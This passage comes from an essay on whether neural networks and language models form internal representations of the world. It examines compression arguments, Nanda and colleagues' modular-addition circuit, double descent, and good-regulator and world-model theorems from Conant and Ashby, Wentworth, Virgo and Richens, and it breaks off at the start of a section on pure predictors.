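Whether premise 2 holds depends on the data. Suppose a book gives the straight-line distance between every two of n towns on flat ground, n(n − 1)/2 distances in all. A map can replace them with 2n − 3 numbers, two coordinates for each town minus three because the map's position and orientation don't matter. For 1,000 towns, the book has 499,500 numbers and the map has 1,997. Pythagoras's theorem, stated once, is enough to calculate every distance from the map.

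With three towns, however, the map replaces three distances with three numbers, so it saves no space. The map also doesn't help if the book covers 1,000 towns but gives only their distances from the capital, because that list has 999 numbers, about half as many as the map. The shortest description of the text includes the layout of the towns only if the text depends on that layout in enough different ways.

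A model can fit its data without representing the domain when a simpler regularity predicts the right answers. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that researchers trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. In their data, photographs that included a ruler were more often of malignant lesions, and the network came to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. A ruler is easier to detect than a cancer, and it was a useful clue in those photographs.

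Representationalists can answer that such shortcuts depend on narrow data. Text from the web covers so many situations that a network would need a vast number of shortcuts, and eventually the general fact takes less capacity to store, as the map does for 1,000 towns. This is plausible for facts that matter in all sorts of text, such as that dropped things fall or that people act on what they believe, but less plausible for the street plan of a village that a few web pages mention, mostly in the same phrases.

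Experiments also suggest that a shortage of memory changes what networks learn. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has about one bit of memory for every 520 tokens, so it cannot have memorised more than a small fraction of the text. When they trained their own models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full. When the data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less and relied more on reusable patterns.

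This supports part of the moderate claim, but the patterns need not be about the world. To separate memorisation from generalisation in real text, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a larger language model trained on more text. Roughly, they did not count text as memorised if the larger model also predicted it well. Knowledge of grammar and stock phrases can therefore count as generalisation just as easily as knowledge of geography.

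A network may also store facts about the world one by one. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore store about 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Such a model could store separate facts about many subjects and represent the underlying structure of only a few.

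Premise 3 is also weak because the usual loss measures only L(D|M), how well the model predicts the data, and not how simply it does so. No general procedure can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, since the length of that description is uncomputable. Training stops at some description that predicts well, and which one depends on the network's design and the training method. The argument from compression therefore supports the moderate claim by giving a reason to expect representations of the world, but it does not show that they are necessary.

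The writer Ted Chiang used compression to argue for the opposite conclusion in 2023, when he called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file stores a photograph by dividing it into small squares, describing each as a mixture of standard light and dark patterns, and dropping fine detail. A JPEG of a cat is much smaller than the original image, although the method uses no information about cats. Yetman replies that compression and representation are not alternatives, because a system might form representations by compressing. Both points can be true, because moderate compression can rely on smooth or repetitive patterns in the data, and a compressor needs information about what cats look like only once it has exhausted those patterns.

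### The argument from capability

The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning …* (2026).

A representationalist can argue from this result as follows:

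1. Nobody had solved the problem, so the model could not have copied the solution from its training data.
2. Blind trial and error could not have found the solution.
3. The best remaining explanation is that the model represents the mathematical objects involved.

Premise 1 is true, and it counts against the more dismissive forms of deflationism. Yetman quotes Dentella and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that language models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns". That claim is false of this model, unless "pattern" means any regularity at all.

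Premise 2 follows from the arithmetic in the argument from size. Even if a proof takes only 3,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. Almost none of them is a proof of anything, so something must have guided the search very well.

The difficulty is with premise 3. Yetman argues that behaviour alone never settles whether a system has a representation. In his example, a driver called Maha is going home by a familiar route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, which she has never driven to from that spot. She comes home with the children. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, but she may also have tried every road until she reached the school, or turned right at each corner out of habit in a place where that happens to lead there. Coming home alone would not have proved that she had no map, because roadworks could have blocked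 every route.

Maha can try every road because a neighbourhood has few of them, but no mathematician or machine can try every possible proof. Still, something other than a representation of the objects could guide a system's search. A proof checker confirms each step by applying fixed rules to symbols, and its success gives us no reason to think it represents points in a plane. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, but a system might do it by learning which manipulations of symbols tend to lead to a proof.

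Representationalists have a good reply, at least for mathematics, where objects are largely defined by their relations to other objects. If a system's internal states mirror those relations and guide its choice of steps, it seems to have most of what representing the objects requires. A long new proof, in which each step must fit the others, is also easier to explain if the system keeps track of the objects than if it relies on a loose collection of verbal habits. Such a proof is therefore evidence for representation, though it does not show which internal states produced it. The evidence is also limited to mathematics, since a system might represent points and distances well and still have no model of bears or coconuts.

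### Yetman's defence

Because no behaviour is conclusive, Yetman defends representation in two stages, first by ruling out the main alternative, memorised lookup, and then by appealing to experiments on networks' internal states. In memorised lookup, the parameters encode pairs of inputs and outputs, and the network retrieves an answer without computing it. A lookup table for multiplication that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12, but a system that represents numbers and has a method for combining them can. If language models relied on lookup alone, they should fail on inputs unlike those in their training data.

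Yetman describes two cases in which networks did not fail. In the first, a network learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and still made legal moves in parts of the game that its training data had left out. In the second, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired a colour's name with its code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue (orange is 255, 165, 0). They then tested the model on colours from a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among the model's three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the experimenters paired codes and names at random.

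The model might have memorised ordinary colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also changed all the codes in a way that preserved the relations between colours. The model did just as well, at 36 per cent. A memorised list of codes does not explain this, but a representation of how colours relate to one another would. The model still missed most of the colours, partly because the scoring was strict. An answer of "wine" counted as wrong if the listed name was "dark red".

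A defender of lookup can propose a looser kind of table that groups similar inputs together. Yetman considers a translation program that groups English words by the pairs of letters they contain. It has stored "kitten" with the French word *chaton*. Given the new word "kitty", it finds the pairs ki, it and tt in both words and outputs *chaton*, which is a reasonable translation. Yetman argues that the program still uses representations, because it compares the new word with stored representations of features of its input.

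That reply works, but it shows how little "representation" need imply here. The program represents spelling but has no representation of cats. It would translate "kitchen" as *chaton* too, because "kitchen" also shares three pairs with "kitten" (ki, it and en).

In the second stage, Yetman relies on interventions, including one in which researchers changed the Othello network's record of a square and its predicted moves changed to match. Yetman concludes that representations drive the behaviour of language models in some cases and memorised lookup does in others. This defeats the view that language models are nothing but lookup tables. It does not establish that training tends to produce representations of the domain, because the features Yetman has in mind may belong only to the text. To show that, researchers need cases like "kitten" and "kitchen", in which the form of the text and its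 subject suggest different answers.

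## How far the comparison with simple curve fitting holds

Researchers can look for such cases, but one deflationary argument would make the search pointless. A neural network is a function fitted to data, just like a straight line through a scatter of points, and nobody thinks the line represents anything. A slogan for this argument, "The line is just a line," comes from *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation* (Davis, 2024), although Davis was making a different point.

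### Loss function and domain

The essay calls neural networks "function approximators" to break the habit of picturing them as trained animals that might turn on their owners. Davis's remark about the line responds to a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, that training a network on a loss function does not create a representation of that function inside it. Davis agrees, but asks why anyone would want one. The loss only determines how the choice of line responds to the data.

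Suppose three thermometers in a room read 18, 19 and 26 degrees, and someone wants to summarise the readings in one number. Minimising the sum of the squared gaps between that number and the readings gives the mean, 21. Minimising the sum of the absolute gaps gives the median, 19. The choice of loss changes the result by two degrees, but both results are estimates of the room's temperature, not of a gap. A model can therefore represent its domain without representing its loss function.

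Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected in a comment below the essay that arguments of this kind prove too much. A tiger is "just" a set of atoms but can still bite, and a program is "just" a list of bits but can still run. This is a good reply to anyone who treats "just" as an argument. Gwern also suggested that a line could represent squared-error minimisation after all, if the points it passes through encoded algorithms. That is less convincing, because somebody has to choose the encoding, and with a free choice anything can represent anything.

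Davis answered that the essay was for people who had absorbed the picture of the animal without reading the textbooks. The essay concedes that functions are so general that a function approximator might implement an agent.

Someone who wants to use the slogan against representations of the domain needs a longer argument:

1. A line fitted to data does not represent what the data is about.
2. A neural network is a function fitted to data in the same way.
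3. Adding parameters to a function that does not represent anything cannot make it represent something.
4. Therefore a neural network does not represent what its data is about.

Premise 1 is plausible. The slope of a line fitted to measurements of a falling stone carries information about gravity, but the line has no further steps that could use it. If that is why the line fails to represent gravity, premise 3 is doubtful, because a larger function can have parts that use what other parts have computed.

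### What carries over

Premise 2 is largely true. Training works on the same principle in both cases, and many networks compute functions made of straight pieces. A neuron that turns negative numbers into zero produces a line with one bend. Two such neurons, one for x and one for −x, add up to a V shape, and enough of them can approximate any continuous curve on a limited range. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are also functions fitted to data, but one of Davis's commenters points out that they are not piecewise linear, because a step called attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

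Networks also depend on their data as much as fitted lines do. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained an image network on photographs with randomly shuffled labels. It memorized nearly all the labels but could not label new photographs correctly. When trained with the correct labels, the same network did well on both the training photographs and new ones.

Even the ability of very large networks to generalise has a counterpart in simple curve fitting. Many networks have more parameters than examples and still predict well, although textbooks warn that a model with too many parameters will fit chance details of its examples and predict badly. As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak where the model has barely enough parameters to match every example, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

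A toy case has all three stages. Suppose an output is always the average of two inputs, and there are two training examples. In the first, both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. In the second, the inputs are 1 and 1.01, so the output should be 1.005, but a measurement error changes it to 1.1. The task is to predict the output for inputs of 1 and 1.1. The correct output is 1.05.

- With one weight, on the first input only, the best fit is a weight of 1.05. It misses both examples slightly and predicts 1.05.
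- With a weight for each input, the formula can match both examples exactly, but only if the weights are −9 and 10. It then predicts 2. The examples are so alike that a small error in one of them forces the weights to be huge.
- Now add a third input that has nothing to do with the output, and that happened to be 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. Infinitely many sets of weights match both examples. The set with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.5, 0.5 and 0.095. It predicts 1.05 if the irrelevant input is 0 in the new case, and about 1.15 if it is 1.

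The useless third weight has absorbed the error in the bad measurement and left the other two weights almost exactly right. Ordinary training finds this smallest solution by default if the weights start near zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes for linear regression. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, traces the peak to the smallest singular value of the data, which is close to zero when the examples barely distinguish some combinations of the inputs.

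Having many parameters does not by itself make a model fit well. Another commenter on Davis's essay objects that a polynomial with seven billion parameters would fit badly, which is true of a naive fit. But Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fits data well with a polynomial of degree 150 by adding a penalty that grows with the power of x, so that the polynomial uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. Wilson calls this preference for low powers a soft inductive bias, and argues that such biases explain double descent in both networks and linear models. Physicists had described double descent by 1989.

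Neural networks do not match linear regression perfectly. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) finds that a network's error can peak twice as the number of examples grows. One peak comes when the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions, as in linear regression, and the other when it equals the number of parameters. *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model* tentatively suggests that the comparison works because each change to a network's weights may mostly affect a small cluster of similar inputs, within which the network is nearly linear.

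Given double descent, representationalists cannot treat good predictions from a model with surplus parameters as a sign that it represents its domain, because a formula with three weights can also predict well with surplus parameters. But this gives deflationists little support, since two models can have similar error curves and compute their answers in quite different ways.

### Interpolation in place of rules

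Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, build the comparison with curve fitting into a theory of both brains and artificial networks. A network with enough examples can interpolate, or predict cases that lie among those examples, without the rule behind the data, because it needs only examples close to the new case. It needs the rule to extrapolate, or predict cases beyond the examples.

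A network with about 180,600 weights was trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range almost perfectly but failed outside it. A second network learned to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second. It succeeded at 3 and 4 cycles per second, which its training had left out, but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

They then changed the data instead of the network. It still followed the sine wave between −5 and 5, but followed a randomly generated path outside that interval. The first network, trained on 30,000 points from the whole range, fitted all of it. A scientist who had discovered the sine rule in the middle would have predicted the rest wrongly. Hasson and colleagues think real life is more like this second case, too complicated for a simple rule but rich in examples.

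They argue that a large network will succeed only if the world has stable structure, the examples cover it densely and widely, and the network has many dimensions in which to encode it. Training must also reward something useful and discourage wild fits between the examples. They call the resulting models "weakly representational". They regard any rule a researcher finds inside one as a by-product of the data, and say the network does not use it to extrapolate.

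The sine experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction within a range does not require the general law. The theory is weaker on what makes one case close to another. One of its own examples is FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people. FaceNet turns the 145,200 numbers in a picture into 128, and is trained to place pictures of the same person close together. Two strangers in the same light may be more alike, pixel by pixel, than one person at noon and at dusk. Interpolation works on the 128 numbers because the earlier layers have computed something that depends mainly on who the person is, not on the light.

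A later defence of the theory, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, accepts something close to this. It holds that with enough data, the internal representations of direct-fit models approximate the objects and scenes that cause the images, which is the moderate representationalist claim applied to vision.

A network may still use a rule that it learned from data, just as a taxi driver uses knowledge of a city gained by driving there.

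### What layers add

Wilson, who plays down most of the supposed differences between networks and older models, thinks one difference is large. Most curve fitting uses a formula such as

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

where a person picks the functions φ in advance, for instance x, x² and x³, and training sets only the weights w. A network's training sets the functions φ as well. Suppose the task is to tell from a photograph how far a face has turned. Faces at the same angle can have very different pixels, but a network can learn internal quantities that are similar whenever the angles are. Wilson reports that it can then recognise a turn of 60 degrees after seeing only quite different angles. Some other methods can also learn their own φ, so this ability does not belong to networks alone.

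Layers also let a network reuse its intermediate results. For example, two neurons can compute a function that folds the stretch from 0 to 1 in half, doubling any number up to ½ and turning any larger x into 2 − 2x. Applying the fold ten times in a row takes 20 neurons and gives a zigzag with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, straight pieces. The same 20 neurons in a single layer can make at most 21 pieces, because each adds at most one bend. The deep network makes more pieces because each fold acts on the result of the previous one.

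No part of the zigzag represents anything, so intermediate results are not enough for representation. They do allow later steps to use earlier results, which the straight line did not.

### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in detail the intermediate results in one small transformer. The network learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where 55 + 71 is 13 because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 55 is next to 56. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, each with the correct answer.

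The procedure found in the model's weights is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3.

1. The network gives each number a place on a circle. At 30 degrees an hour, 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network stores each place as a cosine and a sine, about (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
2. It combines the two places by the rules cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Here the cosine is −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and the sine is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. These belong to an angle of 90 degrees.
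3. It scores every possible answer by how close its place z is to the result, using cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z. The answer 3, at 90 degrees, scores 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

The procedure needs no separate step for passing 12, because 450 degrees and 90 degrees are the same place.

With 113 places on the circle, the answers next to the correct one would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network avoids this problem by using five circles. Each step from one number to the next moves 14 places round the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places round the others. The correct answer scores 1 on all five, for a total of 5. If the circles count equally, the answers on either side of it each total about −2, and no wrong answer totals more than about 2.6.

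To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in the activations that correspond to the five circles, a cosine and a sine for each circle, and kept everything else. The loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. When they instead removed everything but the five circles from the output scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent. So the network uses the rule that researchers can find in it, contrary to what *Direct-fit to nature* would suggest.

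For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples instead of using the rule. It soon answered every example correctly but did badly on new pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes the circles gradually formed, with little visible improvement. Then the memorised part faded and accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. It depended on weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero, or on some similar pressure towards simplicity.

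As *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising solution and a general one that achieves the same fit with smaller weights. They correctly predicted that a network that has learned the rule can lose it if training continues on only a few examples, because memorising those examples then takes smaller weights than applying the rule.

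This history counts against another of Davis's slogans, "the model is the dataset". The dataset was the same throughout, and the network fitted it perfectly both before and after it learned to add. The history also counts against premise 3. The finished network is a function fitted to data, but it has internal states that correspond to places on a clock, and its later steps depend on them.

The network never had to extrapolate, as defenders of direct fit can point out, because all 113 numbers occurred in training and the new pairs were scattered among the old ones. But the network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, which have no intermediate values, so it could interpolate only after it had arranged them on circles. The arrangement that worked was the one that matches the rule for adding.

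One small network with a single task cannot show how common such mechanisms are, and Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual work. Zhong and colleagues, in earlier work described in *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), found that some networks use the circles as described here and others use them in a second, less familiar way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract procedure.

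### Numbers or symbols?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change in this network as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". A deflationist can answer that the network only turns symbols into other symbols, and that it is the researcher who interprets them as numbers.

The deflationist is right in an exact sense, because nothing in training settles which symbol means 1. Doubling every number on the 113-hour clock turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 6 + 8 = 14, which is also true, and every other sum stays true as well. Multiplying by any whole number from 1 to 112 works equally well, so 112 ways of assigning numbers to the symbols fit the network's data. The symbols could just as well name the positions of a gearwheel with 113 teeth. The network also does not represent 55 as an amount, because on a clock 55 is not more than 54.

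The description "it only turns symbols into symbols" also fits the network after 1,400 passes, when it had memorised its examples and failed on most others, so the description can't explain why the finished network gets new pairs right. The explanation has to include the fact that the finished network's states combine in the same way as positions on a clock. These states carry information about those positions, mirror the relations among them and determine the answer, which is enough for representation by Yetman's standard.

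The place of the sum on each circle meets some, but not all, of the stricter criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. It is a learned world model, because finding it requires multiplication, which no linear function of the two input symbols can do. The interventions showed that it is also causal. But it is not emergent, because a linear function of the output scores can recover it.

So the network represents the structure of addition on a clock, but nothing settles which things have that structure. For clock numbers, the structure may be all there is to represent, since there is little more to them than how they combine. But a gearwheel is also made of metal and sits in a particular machine. Even if a network's states mirrored the gearwheel's positions perfectly, it would still be an open question whether they were about the gearwheel.

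## What the theorems prove about prediction, control and models

Several theorems are said to prove that every successful system must contain a model of its surroundings. Most are about control, in which a system acts on its surroundings and has to get good results. Others are about pure prediction, which is closer to the basic task of a language model. "Model" means something different in almost every theorem, and in some a system needs very little to count as having one.

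### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." In their set-up, a system is in a random state S, such as the day's weather. A regulator observes S and takes an action R, such as heating a room. Together S and R determine an outcome Z, such as the room's temperature. They call a regulator good if it minimizes the entropy of Z, which is the average surprise in learning the outcome.

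Suppose half of all days are hot and half are cold. On hot days the regulator always brings the room to 20 degrees. On cold days it picks at random between a strong setting, which gives 20 degrees, and a weak one, which gives 15. The room is at 20 degrees three-quarters of the time, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always picks the strong setting, the entropy falls to zero. In general, a regulator that responds to one state with actions leading to different outcomes can lower the entropy by sticking to the action whose outcome is more common overall. If two actions lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random doesn't raise the entropy, but Conant and Ashby count it as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always responds to the same state with the same action, or R = f(S) in symbols.

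The theorem establishes only this, which is far less than its title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the function f may be constant. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees in all weather, the simplest optimal regulator is a heater that is always off, which carries no information about the weather. The proof also lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, so the regulator never has to infer it. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a useful result either, since a heater that keeps a bedroom at 60 degrees all year is perfect by this measure.

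The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is a more demanding result from control engineering. Under this principle, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain kind of disturbance must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates the disturbance. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains that the principle applies under strict conditions and that its standard version covers only linear systems.

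Cruise control shows why. Suppose a car starts up a long, even slope that takes 10 extra units of throttle. A controller that adds 5 units for every kilometre per hour of lost speed will leave the car about 2 kilometres per hour too slow, because at the right speed it would add nothing. If a controller keeps a running total of past shortfalls, the total grows until it supplies all 10 units and then stays there, with the car at exactly the right speed. The slope is constant, so the controller needs a part that can hold a constant value without further input. To cancel a regular swell, a ship's stabiliser needs a part that oscillates with the same period as the waves.

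This counts as a model because part of the controller changes with the disturbance and guides the controller's actions. But it copies only the disturbance's pattern over time. A steady headwind would leave the same running total as a slope, so nothing in the controller determines whether the total represents hills or wind.

Ruffini also proves a theorem that is not restricted to linear systems. He treats the world and the regulator as two interacting programs, and counts a regulator as good if the world's output is easier to compress with the regulator than without it. The theorem assumes that shorter programs are more probable to begin with. If the regulator saves Δ bits and the shortest descriptions of the two programs share M bits of information, the probability of that pair given the output is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). For a pair with nothing in common and a saving of 20 bits,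 this limit is the constant times about one in a million. Here "model" means only shared information, so a key contains a model of its lock, because anyone who has the key can describe the lock more briefly.

### Remembering before the task is known

The researcher John Wentworth proved a stronger version of the good regulator theorem in 2021 by adding a delay. His regulator receives some data and selects how much of it to keep before it receives one of many possible tasks. It then has to act using what it kept.

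For example, a forecaster might study a week of barometer records, write something on a card and throw the records away. A bookmaker then names a price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. The forecaster should buy the ticket if the probability of rain is higher than the price in pounds. If the price is always 50 pence, the card only needs to say "buy" or "don't buy". But if the bookmaker can name any price, the card must be different for each probability. At 61 pence, for instance, the forecaster should buy if the probability is 0.62 and refuse if it is 0.60. Records that lead to the same probability can share a card, and they will if the cards hold as little information as possible.

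Wentworth's theorem generalises this example. Let X be the data and S the state of the system. Suppose that any two different probability distributions over S lead to different best actions in at least one possible task. Then an optimal regulator that keeps as little information as possible must keep exactly P(S|X), the probabilities of the system's states given the data. This goes well beyond Conant and Ashby's result, because the regulator now has an internal record that carries information about the system and guides all its later actions.

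The theorem depends largely on the limit on memory. Without it, the forecaster could attach the barometer records to the card and calculate the probability only when the bookmaker calls. The range of tasks also matters, since a card used only for bets on rain need not mention wind. The theorem doesn't determine what form the record takes. The forecaster could use unrelated code words for 0.60 and 0.61, so similar probabilities need not have similar records.

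Training a neural network roughly matches the theorem's setup. The parameters retain information from the training data before any question is asked, and the questions vary widely. But ordinary training does not minimise the information the parameters hold, which also weakened the argument from compression. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect networks to keep track of the states behind their data, but it does not guarantee that they do.

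### Beliefs for a thermostat

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) covers every good regulator, including those with "unnecessary complexity", by changing what having a model means. The agent has internal states. Each state determines an action, and each sensor reading moves the agent to its next state. An observer decides which combinations of agent and environment states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some collection of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

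Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its thermostat switch is on and cools by one degree a minute when the switch is off. The switch goes off when the room reaches 21 degrees, goes on when it falls to 18, and otherwise stays as it is. If the goal is to keep the room between 18 and 21 degrees, the switch is on only at 18, 19 or 20 degrees and off only at 19, 20 or 21.

An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees. After another minute of heating, the room should be at 19, 20 or 21. If the switch stays on, the room cannot be at 21, which leaves 19 or 20. The belief attached to "on" also includes 18, but this is still consistent because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details. If the switch goes off, the room is at 21, which is consistent with the belief attached to "off". So the thermostat's states change as the beliefs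 of a reasonable but forgetful person would.

The theorem shows that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can credit it with beliefs that change consistently with its sensor readings and always imply that it is meeting its goal. But the observer chooses the goal and the interpretation. Someone who thinks the thermostat's job is to keep the room between 10 and 30 degrees can attribute vaguer beliefs to the same switch, namely that the room is between 10 and 20 degrees when the switch is "on" and between 19 and 30 when it is "off". Virgo and colleagues take this approach from Dennett and, like him, regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real.

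The beliefs may also be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, so it has a model under the theorem, but it has only one state and its "belief" about the door never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues use this contrast to reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers of regulators should always start by building a model.

By this standard, every Brooks robot that performed its task reliably had a model, so the robots are not counterexamples. But the result gives representationalists little support, because the doorstop also has a model by the same standard. A more useful theorem would show how much a regulator's internal states must vary with the state of its environment, a question that Virgo and colleagues think deserves further work.

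### What distant goals reveal

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind require much more of the agent and prove that it contains a much richer model. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action moves it to a new state with fixed probabilities. The agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, has at least two possible actions and never acts at random. Its goals are made up of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and may include alternatives.

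Two numbers measure the agent's competence. The depth n is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle. The failure rate d measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with d = 0.5 achieves it with probability at least 0.4.

A world model, in this theorem, is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Such a model covers how the world changes, as the stricter definitions require. The theorem states that the agent's choices determine each transition probability P to within

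√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)))

Suppose a sticky door opens on half of all pushes, so P = 0.5, and the agent can handle goals of depth n = 51 with a failure rate of d = 0.5. Then 2P(1 − P) is 0.5, (n − 1)(1 − d) is 25, and the error bound, the square root of 0.5/25, is about 0.14. Someone who knows nothing about the door can estimate how often it opens to within about 0.14 by giving the agent goals and observing its choices.

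The method is to offer the agent two incompatible ways to succeed. It succeeds if it turns left and the door then opens at most k times in 25 pushes, or if it turns right and the door then opens more than k times. Each push takes two steps, one to reach the door and push and one for the result, so the task takes 51 steps including the first turn. If k is 5, turning right succeeds 99.8 per cent of the time, so a competent agent turns right, but it turns left if k is 20. The smallest k at which it turns left shows roughly how often the door opens.

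A perfect agent would switch at 12 or 13. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse option only if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so for this door it must switch somewhere from 11 to 14. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate between 0.44 and 0.56, which is considerably better than the general formula guarantees.

The estimates improve as the goals get deeper, and at depth 5,001 the maximum error for the sticky door falls to 0.014. But the agent can remain ignorant of rare events. If the door opened on only 1 per cent of pushes, the formula for depth 51 would allow an error of 2.8 percentage points, nearly three times the true value.

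Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent optimal only for immediate goals place no limit on any individual transition probability. If an agent just has to reach a certain state on its next step, it needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely. It makes the same choice when two actions work with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 as when they work with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. If all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal. The theorems therefore don't show that Brooks's simplest robots, which mostly responded to whatever was in front of them, needed a model of the world.

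In an experimental environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the extraction worked even on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. However, these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover a model from behaviour alone, but not that agents built without a model acquire one.

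### Extracting a model and having one

The theorem is about the agent's policy, the rule that determines its action in each situation for each goal. An outsider can extract a model of the world from the agent's behaviour, but this need not mean that any part of the agent represents the world. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

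A lookup table illustrates the difference. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. A table could list whether to turn left or right for each transition and each value of k from 1 to 25, which takes 50,000 entries. Another 400 entries could give directions from every state to every other. This table would handle all the goals that the proof needs. An outsider could extract every transition probability from it, although no entry is itself a probability. Changing one left-or-right entry would change that decision and no others.

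The table works only because the proof uses so few goals. Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the total number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. No table could hold them all, so the argument from size applies to an agent that is competent at all of them. The theorem shows that whatever compact substitute the agent uses determines the transition probabilities. Representationalists therefore have a stronger case if they combine the size argument with the theorem, but even together they do not show that the agent stores the probabilities as separate quantities.

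Cifuentes also extends the theorem in three ways. The first covers agents that make random choices. Such an agent can toss a coin to choose between two incompatible options. This always gives it at least half the best possible chance of success, but an observer learns nothing about the door from its choice. The new proof therefore requires a failure rate below one half, so it does not cover the example above, where the rate is exactly one half.

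The second extension uses simpler goals, each with only two possible sequences of events. Suppose a perfect agent would rather try for one successful push than for three failures in a row. Then P, the probability that a push succeeds, is at least (1 − P)³, so P is at least about 0.32. If the agent would also rather try for two failures in a row than for one success, P is at most (1 − P)², which places it between about 0.32 and 0.38.

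The third extension covers agents that see only part of their environment, or none of it. An agent that sees nothing can still satisfy these goals by wandering at random, because it will keep returning to the door. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, whether to go left or right. But the goals in this proof refer to the real states of the environment, such as whether the door opened. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. For example, if all states look the same, learning about them would not help the agent reach a goal about how things look. A language model's basic training resembles the case where goals refer only to observations, because its loss depends only on text.

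Another limit is that the transition probabilities capture how often each barometer reading occurs with each kind of weather without settling which causes the other. An agent that only has to cope with new goals doesn't need to know the cause, but an agent that has to keep succeeding after someone tampers with the barometer does. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that agents able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

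### What a perfect predictor must track

A pure predictor pursues no goals, so the theorems about control do not apply to it directly. The relevant theory is computational mechanics, which studies what a system needs to predict a sequence as well as possible.

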